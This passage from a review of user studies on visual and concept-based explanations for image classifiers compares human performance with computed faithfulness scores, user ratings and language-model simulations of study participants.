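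The study is strong evidence against this display but weaker evidence about concept explanations in general, because it tested one method of discovering concepts, on one unusual network, with images the team had designed to be difficult for methods that highlight regions. CRAFT uses a related factorisation but chooses concepts by their effect on the output, and TCAV and concept bottlenecks do not require the user to guess a concept from highlighted regions. The problem of features that share a region also occurs in real photographs. Sixt and colleagues mention faces, where signs of race and gender overlap. Snow behind a wolf does not pose this problem, because it occupies its own region.

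### CRAFT on wolves, leaves and foxes

Fel and colleagues ran CRAFT through the three prediction tasks that Colin and colleagues had used for heatmaps, again showing explanations only during training. One group saw CRAFT's panels of crops together with its concept heatmaps, and another saw only the panels. A third group saw concepts from ACE, the older algorithm that appears in the prototype study by Davoodi and colleagues. Averaging the scores from the three sessions gives these accuracies:

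| Explanation in training | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Best heatmap method for the task | 82.5% | 85.0% | 60.0% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT, panels only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT, panels and concept heatmaps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

Utility is people's score with explanations divided by their score without them. In the task with wolves and huskies, it was 1.53 for CRAFT and 1.34 for Grad-CAM. People who saw the full version of CRAFT made about a third as many mistakes as those who saw Grad-CAM, the best result for any explanation in these tasks.

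The panels alone were only about two points better than Grad-CAM. Most of CRAFT's lead came from adding the concept heatmaps, so people seem to have needed to see both what the concept was, such as snow, and where it occurred in the photograph.

On leaves, CRAFT beat the best heatmap by about one point, with Utilities of 1.15 and 1.13, a difference that could easily be chance. On foxes, people with CRAFT did worse than people with no explanation, and people with ACE did worse still. Viewers probably have the same difficulty with a panel of ears or fur as with a heatmap over the ears.

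Each concept group had only 22 to 32 people. The scores for heatmaps and for no explanation come from the earlier experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to see heatmaps or concepts. Differences between the two sets of recruits could explain a gap of one or two points, but could hardly explain the 12-point gap on wolves.

The wolf result and the one from Sixt and colleagues are compatible. Both teams presented discovered concepts to participants as image regions. These regions helped a great deal when the cue had its own location in the image, but misled people when several features shared a location.

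Fel and colleagues also found that people can usually see what the crops in a panel have in common. In their test, 73 volunteers saw five crops from the same class, four from one concept and one from another, and had to pick the odd one out. Machine-learning experts were right 70% of the time and lay people 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. CRAFT can split a concept into narrower ones by repeating the factorisation in an earlier layer. With these narrower concepts, the scores rose to 75% and 67%, but the gain was significant only for lay people.

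### How many concepts can people handle?

Named concepts save viewers from guessing what a highlighted region means, but explanations often contain many of them. In one example from Ramaswamy and colleagues, a bed adds 4.2 points to the score for "bedroom", a coffee table subtracts 1.5, sky adds 1.3, and the list continues through 37 concepts. The class with the highest total is the predicted label.

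To test whether people can use such a list, they recruited 125 Mechanical Turk workers. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which ones were present in a photograph, while the computer added up the points for four possible scenes. A fourth group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts. Everyone had to work out which scene the classifier had predicted.

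| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Time per image | Classifier's output predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column gives the scene that received the most points based on the participants' own marks. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the correct concepts led to the classifier's label, so participants who recognized every concept correctly would have scored 100%. They got more than a third of the answers wrong because they overlooked objects or marked ones that were not there. People had the same difficulty with ProtoTree's prototypes.

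People shown concept explanations scored less than five points higher than people shown example images. Scores varied so much within each group of about 30 people that the difference could be due to chance, and the examples took less time. The experiment had no heatmap group, so it does not show whether concept explanations work better than heatmaps.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should have no more than 32 concepts. The evidence for this exact limit is mostly participants' preferences. When asked to weigh simplicity against accuracy, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% preferred 64. Participants got steadily worse at recognizing concepts as the lists grew, but their predictions were no worse with 32 concepts than with 16, and nobody made predictions with more than 32. The limit is still a useful warning, because some methods use more than a thousand concepts.

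Another problem is that the classifier may not use the concepts at all. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that many concepts are harder for a network to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain, so a network may not identify a bedroom by first recognising a bed. They trained simple models to detect each concept and scored them in percentages, with higher scores meaning more reliable detection. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the concepts in its explanation ranged from 39.9% for toilets down to 9.6% for screen doors.

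If a network detects bathrooms better than bathtubs, it probably doesn't rely mainly on bathtubs to detect bathrooms. Bathtubs may just tend to appear in the same photographs. If so, a person could fully understand an explanation based on bathtubs and still be wrong about how the network works.

### Correcting the concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, the label depends on the concept values by design, so users know the concepts matter. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested whether this helps people make decisions. Earlier work had shown that a bottleneck model becomes more accurate when a computer replaces its wrong concept values with the true ones. Furby and colleagues let people make these corrections themselves, using sliders.

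Their first study involved 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each classified ten photographs as either malignant melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The classifier was right on 70% of these photographs and based its label on 22 concepts such as "plaque" and "scale". All the participants could see and change the concept values, and half also saw heatmaps.

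The doctors with heatmaps were right 81.7% of the time, and those without them 75.0%. The difference is not significant with so few participants. Every group worked with concepts, so the study cannot show whether the concepts helped.

The doctors made 93 changes with the sliders, only 14 of which altered the classifier's label. Their changes mostly made the concept values more accurate, but did not generally make the label more accurate. Furby and colleagues take this to mean that the classifier and the doctors gave weight to different concepts. A doctor who corrects "scale" and sees no change in the diagnosis learns something about how the classifier uses that concept, but does not get a better diagnosis.

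Doctors agreed with the classifier 81.8% of the time when they didn't move any sliders, which was more often than the classifier was right. In cases where they moved a slider, they had agreed with the classifier's original label only 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues suggest that interventions helped doctors adjust their trust to the classifier's real accuracy. But doctors may instead have moved the sliders because they already doubted the label.

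The second study did have a control group. 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with advice from a classifier that was given a picture of the cards. Its concepts included the player's total and the dealer's first card, and its label was the best next move. One version of the classifier chose the best move 98.9% of the time. The other, trained partly on cards of a different design, did so 81.3% of the time. For each version, some players saw only the suggested move, some also saw the concepts, and some could both see and change the concepts.

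Players who saw the concepts chose the best move more often than those who saw only the suggestion. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.042) on a one-sided test, which tests only for improvement and so makes significance easier to reach. Sliders brought no significant further gain, but players who used them agreed with the classifier more often, so they may have come to trust it more without playing better.

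Blackjack suits concept explanations well, as circuit boards suited heatmaps. A player can check the cards to see whether the classifier has read the hand correctly, and if it has, the player has good reason to follow its advice. Concepts for a skin lesion are less certain, and a doctor who confirms all of them still has to decide which diagnosis they support. Dermatologists did gain slightly from explanations that named features of a mole, which suggests that concepts may help in medicine too.

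### Concepts from sparse autoencoders

Much recent work on discovered concepts uses sparse autoencoders. Their purpose is to deal with a common difficulty in reading a network, which is that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and car fronts. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites the activations e of an image patch as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

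e ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

There are usually many more directions d than activations, and training forces almost all the amounts z to be zero for any given patch. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, stands for one thing that people can recognise.

There is good evidence that people recognise such directions more easily than single units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, showed 481 people nine images that strongly activated either one unit or one direction found by CRAFT. Participants then chose which of two new images shared the same pattern. They chose correctly more often with directions, and the advantage grew in deeper layers of the network.

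But people can succeed at this task by elimination. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, replaced the strongly activating images with ones that revealed almost nothing about the unit. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, when guessing should have given 50%.

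The 2026 study therefore used tasks without answer options, so participants could not work by elimination. It covered features extracted with sparse autoencoders from six vision transformers, a common type of network in current image systems. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps of where it was active, and a synthetic image optimised to activate it. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in their own words. The analysis included 377 people.

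The click score accounts for some features being active over most of an image and others only in a small spot. A click at a point with average activity scores 50, and a click on the strongest point scores 100. For example, if the average activity is higher than the activity at 70% of the pixels, and the activity at the clicked point is higher than at 85% of them, the click ranks halfway between the average and the strongest point and scores 50 + 50 × (85 − 70) / (100 − 70) = 75.

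| Network | Typical click score | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 3.68 |

People could locate features at rates well above chance in every network, and they did best with ViT-B, which was trained on labelled photographs. The four networks in the lower rows are foundation models, which are trained on very large collections without class labels and serve as a basis for many tasks. Their features were no easier to understand, even though these models are more capable. Features that were active in a small area were easier to understand than diffuse ones, which fits the idea that people do well when a concept has a clear location in the image.

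These results measure how well people understand a feature. Participants did not have to predict the network's label, and someone who knows exactly where a "wheel" feature will be active may still not know whether the network will classify the image as a bus or a truck. The correct places to click were also determined from heatmaps, which only estimate where a feature is active, although a second attribution method gave broadly the same ranking of networks.

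Two other recent tests also could not show whether people understood the classifier any better. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) asked 16 students whether each feature they saw was interpretable, and they answered "yes", "maybe" or "no". *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) asked 32 people to choose the best name for a feature from several options, and they preferred the new method's names to those from an older one. A good name does make a feature easier to discuss.

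Computed measures cannot yet fill this gap. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared the usual quality scores for sparse autoencoders in image models. The scores did not agree with one another or with an automated test of how well a verbal description predicts a feature's activity.

People's sense that they understand a feature is also unreliable. In the 2026 study by Colin and colleagues, participants were most confident when describing features from DINOv2, but these features had the lowest click scores and the least agreement between different people's descriptions.

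## Can computed scores or users' ratings replace tests of understanding?

Researchers usually evaluate a new explanation method by computing a quality score from its heatmaps or asking users what they think of them, instead of testing what people understand from the method. User studies cost less than researchers often assume. Kim and colleagues paid $70 for one of their Grad-CAM studies with 50 participants, and Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at $50. But designing a study takes time and skill, whereas a program can score thousands of heatmaps without any participants. A computed score could replace a user study if the methods that score better also helped people more.

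### What the scores measure

Localisation scores compare a heatmap with a hand-drawn box around the object in the photograph. In the pointing game, the map scores a hit if its brightest point lies inside the box. An energy-based version measures the share of the map's total brightness that falls inside the box. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the overlap between the box and the highlighted region by the total area they cover.

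Suppose the classifier in the sparrow example recognises song sparrows only by the reeds around them. The photograph has 100 cells, and the box around the bird fills 20 of them. Map A highlights 18 cells, 16 of them in the box. Map B highlights 20 cells, 2 of them in the box and most of them showing reeds.

- Map A: IoU = 16 / (18 + 20 − 16) = 0.73
- Map B: IoU = 2 / (20 + 20 − 2) = 0.05

Map A does far better, although it hides the spurious cue that map B reveals. The placebo maps that Nguyen and colleagues used in 2021 would also do well, because they highlight the most conspicuous object whatever the classifier relies on. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which introduces a method related to Grad-CAM, acknowledges that localisation scores penalise a faithful map when the classifier uses the object's surroundings, but still reports three of them alongside two faithfulness scores.

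The most common faithfulness score is deletion. A program blacks out the photograph bit by bit, starting with the pixels that the map marks as most important, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so lower is better. If the program removes a quarter of the photograph at a time, the two sparrow maps might give these probabilities:

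- Map A (bird first): 0.62, 0.54, 0.30, 0.06, 0.00, with an area of about 0.30
- Map B (reeds first): 0.62, 0.10, 0.04, 0.02, 0.00, with an area of about 0.12

Deletion therefore gives a better score to the map that reveals the cue. Insertion instead restores pixels to a blurred copy of the photograph and measures how fast the probability rises.

These scores can mislead, because a photograph with blacked-out patches resembles nothing in the training images. The probability may fall because the picture has become strange rather than because it has lost the evidence. One remedy is to retrain the classifier on the altered photographs. A benchmark that did so found several attribution methods little better than a random ranking of the pixels, but the retrained classifier is no longer the one that the map explains. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study with breast scans, adds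 that the result depends on how large the removed pieces are, what replaces them, and whether the program tracks the predicted class or the true one. Colin and colleagues point out that a method that itself blacks out patches has an advantage in a test that does the same.

Other scores measure how complicated a map is, on the assumption that people understand simple maps better. One such score is the map's file size as a JPEG, since a single smooth patch compresses to a smaller file than thousands of scattered dots. Robustness scores measure how much the map changes when the photograph changes slightly.

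In questionnaires, users rate statements such as "the saliency maps are useful to evaluate the classifier" or "I would trust the classifier completely", usually from 1 to 5. The ratings record users' opinions of the explanation, which may or may not reflect how well they can use it.

### Comparing the scores with people's results

Nguyen and colleagues checked whether people judged labels better when the heatmap located the object well. They used 150 correctly labelled photographs from each of two datasets, ImageNet and Stanford Dogs. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, people's accuracy correlated at 0.22 with IoU, 0.21 with the pointing game, and 0.15 with a score that counts a map as correct when the IoU exceeds 0.5. For Grad-CAM on Stanford Dogs, and for extremal perturbation on both datasets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

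Even with a correlation of 0.22, localisation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy (0.22² ≈ 0.05). The true relationship could be somewhat stronger, because some maps had only two viewers, which makes their accuracy figures noisy. But people often judged the label correctly when the map missed the object, presumably because they could see the object themselves. The analysis also covers only correct labels, so it does not show whether well-placed maps help people spot wrong ones.

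In the HIVE studies, Kim and colleagues compared three localisation scores for Grad-CAM with participants' answers. The scores barely correlated with participants' confidence in a prediction and had no meaningful relation to which of four explanations they chose. Participants did slightly worse when they knew what the photograph showed. Kim and colleagues suggest that this knowledge led them to favour whichever map best covered the named object, so good localisation may even have misled them.

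Colin and colleagues used deletion scores to measure the faithfulness of the six attribution methods in their three tasks. Faithfulness was weakly, and possibly inversely, related to Utility, their measure of how much a method improves people's predictions. In the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful. With six methods per task, this is weak evidence that faithfulness does harm, but it does not support the idea that a better deletion score means a more useful map.

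File size, as a measure of how simple a map is, predicted usefulness better in one task. The methods with the simplest maps were the most useful in the task with wolves and huskies, but the leaf results were inconclusive, and no method helped in the task with foxes.

The best predictor was a measure of visual similarity that researchers have found to approximate human judgements well. Colin and colleagues used it to compare the regions that each method highlighted in the two classes. The more alike the regions looked, the less the heatmaps helped, and in the fox task they looked very alike for every method. Computing this similarity before a study could usefully warn researchers that heatmaps may not help. However, Colin and colleagues proposed the measure after seeing the results, and with only three tasks, the correlation may mainly reflect the difference between the fox task and the other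 two.

### Three methods, three different verdicts

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared questionnaires, people's performance and computed scores. They tested Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation, which produces thin outlines like a line drawing. They analysed data from 166 graduates in information or communication technology, about half of whom had no experience with saliency maps. Each participant saw maps from only one method.

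In each of 12 rounds, participants looked at three photographs from one ImageNet class, each with its heatmap. They estimated what percentage of that class the classifier, ResNet-50, labels correctly. Then they predicted which of six more photographs from the class the classifier would label correctly. At the end, they rated their satisfaction and trust.

| | Grad-CAM | LIME | Guided backpropagation |
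|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the maps (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.41 | 3.34 |
| Trust in the classifier (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.27 | 3.19 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy, in points | 18.1 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Wrong predictions about photographs | 37% | 40% | 39% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.128 | 0.069 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.874 | 0.850 |
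| Monotonicity (higher is better) | 0.734 | 0.486 | 0.830 |
| Brightness inside the box (higher is better) | 39% | 41% | 44% |
| Entropy (lower is simpler) | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.3 |
| Sensitivity to small changes (lower is better) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.67 |

Monotonicity is a third faithfulness score, which checks whether the class's probability rises in step with the map's values as pixels return.

The ratings did not differ significantly between the methods. People who saw Grad-CAM estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better than both other groups, and predicted its results on single photographs significantly better than the LIME group. Yet guided backpropagation had the best result on four of the seven computed scores. The seventh score, which the table omits, is sparseness. Kares and colleagues rate Grad-CAM best on it because its value was the lowest. They may have misinterpreted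 the score, since a higher value usually means a sparser map, and guided backpropagation, which produces thin outlines, had the highest value. If so, guided backpropagation had the best result on five scores.

Guided backpropagation's success should make anyone doubt the scores. In the two-object test by Selvaraju and colleagues, people could not tell from its pictures which object was being explained. It may do well on deletion because blacking out an object's edges quickly makes any object unrecognisable, whether or not the classifier relied on those particular edges. Kares and colleagues suggest that guided backpropagation may suit audits, where faithfulness matters most. That seems risky, because its pictures show so little about the class in question.

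Grad-CAM's lead was small, and the way the maps were displayed may partly explain it. Grad-CAM's colours were laid over a clearly visible photograph, LIME's over a faint one, and guided backpropagation's map had no photograph behind it, although every group saw the original above the map. No group worked without maps, so the study does not show that Grad-CAM helped. The smaller version of the same network that Nguyen and colleagues used labelled 73% of ImageNet photographs correctly. If the photographs here were similarly easy for the network, someone who expected every label to be right would have made fewer mistakes than any of the three groups.

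Kares and colleagues also tested whether people's estimates were closer for the classes whose maps scored better. They compared seven scores for each of three methods, and 12 of the 21 comparisons were significant. Better scores went with better estimates in only five of these, and with worse estimates in the other seven. For example, maps that changed more when the photograph changed slightly, which counts as a worse score, went with better estimates for both Grad-CAM and LIME. If the sparseness score were reversed, seven results would go in the expected direction and five against it, which is still no basis for choosing a method.

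Deletion and the share of brightness inside the box were the only scores with no significant result in the wrong direction. Localisation may have mattered more here than in the earlier studies because participants were estimating how good the classifier was, and a map that misses the object is a reasonable sign of a bad classifier. But the statistical model accounted only for differences between people, not between classes. With just 12 classes, a few that happened to be hard to judge could have produced several of these results.

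### Setting the correctness in advance

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* points out a common problem with comparisons between methods. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation differ in faithfulness, but also in coarseness, colour and clutter, and any of these could affect what people learn. The paper's experiment with 200 participants therefore varied only the correctness of the heatmaps.

This was possible because the data and the classifier were both artificial. Each plot was a wandering line of 200 points with an added peak (class A) or valley (class B) 30 points long. The line had many bumps of similar size, so people needed the heatmap to find the one that determined the class. A fully correct map highlighted that stretch, and the researchers made other maps less correct by shifting them sideways. The maps marked a place without revealing the class, so participants still had to see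 whether the line went up or down there.

| Overlap with the decisive stretch | Outputs predicted correctly | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People predicted significantly worse with maps that had overlaps of 70% and 55% than with fully correct maps. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, as the true difference could be anything from a loss of almost 15 points to a gain of about 2. This gap in the evidence matters because competing methods may well differ in correctness by about as much as these two conditions.

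Reducing the overlap from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. The paper takes this as a sign of a threshold below which further errors in the map no longer matter. A simpler explanation is that people's scores were already near the 50% expected from guessing, so they could not fall much further.

The averages don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct maps, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the outputs, while many others stayed near chance. With overlaps of 70% or less, nobody scored above 75%. Correct maps seem to have made success possible, but not likely. Of the 23 successful participants, only 12 could name the rule afterwards. The others may have learned to use the map without being able to state the rule.

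This test isolates the effect of correctness much better than any of the image studies, because with a real network nobody knows the fully correct map, and people can recognise a bird without any explanation. The same features make the result less directly applicable to images. Someone who sees a patch beside a bird instead of on it may notice the mistake or mentally correct it, which participants could hardly do with an unfamiliar wavy line. Real heatmaps also go wrong in ways other than shifting one neat region. And the simulated classifier always followed the true rule, so the experiment provides no evidence about correct maps of a classifier that relies on snow.

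Together with the results of Colin and colleagues, the experiment suggests that faithfulness matters but that the usual scores for it predict usefulness poorly. A very unfaithful map can hardly teach people what the classifier does. But the scores measure faithfulness imperfectly, and once a map is reasonably faithful, whether people can learn from it depends on other things.

### Liking an explanation and using it well

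*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether users' ratings predict good decisions. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI predicted whether fat made up more than a given percentage of each meal's nutrients. It was right 75% of the time. One type of explanation showed four meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised.

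In the first experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content of meals and predicted what the AI would decide. They trusted and preferred explanations that showed example meals over those that listed ingredients. In the second, other participants judged the fat content themselves, with the AI's recommendation and the same two types of explanation. They trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but they noticed the AI's errors better with the examples. When the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, the four similar meals shown as examples made the mistake easy to see.

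So a researcher who had relied on ratings from the decision task would have chosen the explanation that was worse at exposing errors. Ratings from the prediction task would have led to the better choice, but only by luck, since people's preferences changed with the task. Buçinca and colleagues think a prediction task makes people study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can ignore it. Results from forward simulation may therefore not hold for real decisions, because it measures what people can learn about a classifier when they try, and they may not try when deciding about a meal or a patient.

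The doctors in the study by Kayser and colleagues likewise ranked written explanations first, although this type misled them most. Buçinca and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when they saw misleading explanations than when they saw ones that revealed the bias.

People also misjudge their own understanding. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how well they understood the explanation method, on a scale where 3 is "fair" and 4 is "good". The average rating was 3.8 after the task and fell to 3.5 once participants learned their scores. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and nobody said they had done better.

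In the experiment with artificial plots, 59% of people with fully correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With an overlap of 55%, 37% still agreed, although as a group they predicted little better than chance. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with performance when the heatmaps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43, depending on the question), but otherwise there was mostly almost no correlation. Researchers seldom know how correct their heatmaps are, so they cannot tell whether the ratings are informative.

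Researchers still often use ratings as evidence. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) produced cleaner heatmaps by training networks to resist small malicious changes to an image and smoothing their internal feature maps. In its user study, 65 graduate students rated heatmaps from an ordinary network and the new one. Agreement that the map gave enough information to understand the decision rose from 2.08 to 3.33 out of 5, and trust in the classification rose from 2.02 to 3.14.

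These large differences show that people prefer the cleaner maps, but not that the students understood the new network better, because nobody asked them to predict what it would do. The trust ratings are also hard to defend as a measure of quality. The students put more trust in the new network's classifications, although it was about ten percentage points less accurate than the old one on ordinary test images from the two collections in the study (80.3% compared with 89.9%, and 80.8% compared with 90.9%). The new network does resist malicious changes far better, but the students were rating their trust in its classifications.

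Ratings are still the right measure of some things, such as whether people will use an explanation at all or find it tiring, because developers have to ask people to find these out.

### Language models as participants

A newer substitute keeps the forward simulation test but uses language models instead of people. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested concept explanations this way, though for classifiers of text, such as film reviews and short biographies, rather than images. A language model receives a description of the task and examples with the classifier's outputs and the concepts behind them. It then predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts shown without explanations.

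Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 such experiments with GPT-4o-mini for about $7, a scale and price that no human study could come close to. They compared five ways of discovering concepts, and non-negative matrix factorisation, which CRAFT uses for images, did best. It also came first in tests with two other language models, and the ranking of explanations was nearly the same for all three. Methods did better when they had good faithfulness scores and simple concepts. This pattern was clearer than the one Colin and colleagues found with people and heatmaps.

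Agreement between language models shows that the test is consistent, but the models may share habits that people do not have. When Poché and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini see the class names, explanations made no detectable difference, probably because the model classified the texts itself. Explanations helped only when names such as "surgeon" were replaced with labels such as "Class_0". *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* later reported the same shortcut.

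A language model also doesn't get tired, and it can keep track of a long list of concepts, whereas people in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues recognised fewer concepts as the list grew. Tests that use a model could therefore favour explanations that are too long for people. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof that people would rank the methods in the same order, and they propose using the simulations to decide which human studies are worth paying for. Before using them this way for images, researchers would need to compare people and models directly on the same test with the same explanations.

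## When do visual explanations help, and why do they often fail?

Of the 68 user studies in Müller's review, 47 had a no-explanation baseline. Of these, 55.3% reported a benefit from heatmaps, 70.2% reported no effect, and 29.8% reported a negative effect. The shares add up to more than 100% because one study can report different outcomes for different tasks, images or measures. For example, Folke and colleagues found that heatmaps made people better at predicting wrong outputs but slightly worse at predicting right ones, so a study like theirs counts as reporting both a benefit and a negative effect.

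The count also gives every outcome the same weight. A study adds one to the first figure whether it found a gain of 20 percentage points or a gain of five points in only one of several conditions. A study with so few participants that it could detect only a huge effect still adds one to the second figure. Müller therefore warns against reading much into the percentages and compares the studies by task instead.

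Heatmaps helped people answer questions about the classifier mostly when its output was wrong, and the evidence was most consistent for finding biases. They helped people answer questions about the image only when the output was right. Müller finds this difference plausible because someone checking a classifier needs to notice that it is doing something odd, while someone classifying an image needs to find the relevant part of it.

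The evidence about images is more limited than this summary suggests. It comes from the retinopathy study by Sayres and colleagues and from studies in which people learned to tell classes apart. Only two of those learning studies asked people to predict the classifier's output. In another, the butterfly lessons by Mac Aodha and colleagues, the heatmaps always explained the correct class, so nobody could compare them with heatmaps for wrong labels. There are also exceptions outside the review, such as the factory workers who overruled more of the classifier's wrong predictions when they had heatmaps.

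Müller included studies regardless of quality, and only 52.9% reported a statistical analysis of people's performance. At least 61.8% of the studies tested lay people, and another 16.2% did not describe their participants, who were probably lay people. Most of the networks were older convolutional ones, with ResNet used in 42.6% of the studies, VGG in 20.6% and Inception in 13.2%. The literature search ended in February 2024. The distinction between questions about the image and questions about the classifier is also blurred. Müller counted "does this piece of an image match this word?" as a question about the image and "do you accept this prediction?" as one about the classifier, but acknowledged that the two tasks have the same structure.

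Researchers have proposed several reasons for this mixed record, and each fits some of the results better than others.

### Knowing the place but not the feature

A heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what feature the network detected there. Colin and colleagues think this limit explains why heatmaps failed on the fox task. Across their three tasks, the more alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, the less the heatmaps helped.

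Müller cites another experiment that supports the same conclusion. People could easily name an image's class from its highlighted pieces when a single object defined the class, but found it harder when the class depended on how objects related to one another or on the whole scene.

The missing feature also explains the harm that Shen and Huang found when the network had confused look-alike objects. It cannot explain the result of the caption experiment by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues. People needed only a location to tell whether the network relied on the picture or the caption, and they still did little better than guessing.

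Showing people the feature that heatmaps leave out does not always help. Müller found that combining heatmaps with concept explanations always worked better than heatmaps alone, but notes that researchers often design such comparisons to show the advantages of a new method. CRAFT, one of the methods compared, had its largest advantage over other heatmaps in the wolf task, where knowing the location was already enough. In the fox task, people who saw its concepts did worse than people who saw no explanation.

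One difficulty with concept explanations is that people have to interpret the concept. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) showed 33 people railway scenes that a simulated AI had classified as dangerous or not. Each decision was explained with snippets from other images that supposedly showed what the AI had recognised. For a picture of someone walking on the tracks, the snippets might show either other people walking on tracks or people doing various things there. The more varied snippets suggest that the AI has learned a useful general rule, since being on the tracks is dangerous whatever the person is doing.

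Müller expected participants to rate the AI equally well in both cases, but they gave it lower ratings for the varied snippets, about as low as when every snippet showed the same wrong action. They did notice when the snippets showed a person in the wrong position relative to the tracks, which matters most for safety. The experiment measured ratings of a fictional AI, so it does not show that people would predict a real one badly. But someone who takes snippets this literally could give a network a lower rating because it generalises well.

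### Plausible maps for wrong labels

A heatmap explains the classifier's label even when the label is wrong, and in many networks the connection between the two is closer still. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, point out that for networks that average each feature map before the final step, a class activation map just rearranges the class's score. Leaving out a constant, such a network computes the score y from the feature maps Aₖ and their weights wₖ like this:

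y = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ [Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i, j)]

The expression in square brackets is the value of the map in one cell, before any negative values become zero. The score is therefore the average of these values. A wrong label with a high score must also have a lot of heat somewhere on its map, so the heat is not independent evidence that the label is right. A viewer could only notice the error from where the heat is.

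Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the position of the heat gives such a warning. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Whenever a network flagged a finding, such as pneumonia, they divided the share of the heat inside the chest region by the share of the image that this region covers. If the region covers half the image and contains 80% of the heat, the result is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. For the convolutional network, the median was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both right and wrong flags.

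The next table gives the probability that a correct flag from this network scores higher than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Confidence is the distance between the network's score and the cut-off for a flag.

| Test images | Heat in the chest region | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The position of the heat helped identify false flags only in Hanoi, and it helped less than confidence did. If doctors there had kept only the more confident half of the flags, the share of false ones would have fallen from 57% to 42%, compared with 50% if they had kept the half with the most concentrated heat. At the training hospital, choosing flags by their heat would have left a slightly higher share of false ones than keeping them all. Adding the heat's position to an error detector that already used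 confidence did not meaningfully improve it at any site.

This computation involved no human participants, and its measure is crude. A radiologist can judge whether the heatmap highlights the right structure within the chest, which may be more informative. Even so, the result is evidence against the simplest use of a heatmap, checking that the network relied on roughly the right part of the body.

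When people see a sensible map, they tend to infer that the label is right. Müller lists several studies in which heatmaps made people agree with the classifier more often without making them more accurate. Well-placed maps can even be a disadvantage, since they may increase agreement with wrong labels as well as right ones. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) mentions other causes of overreliance. People who see an explanation before forming their own view may anchor on it, and many may not think about the explanation at all.

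As with the nearest neighbours for dogs, people can be more accurate by agreeing with the classifier more often when most of its labels are right, even if they are no better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

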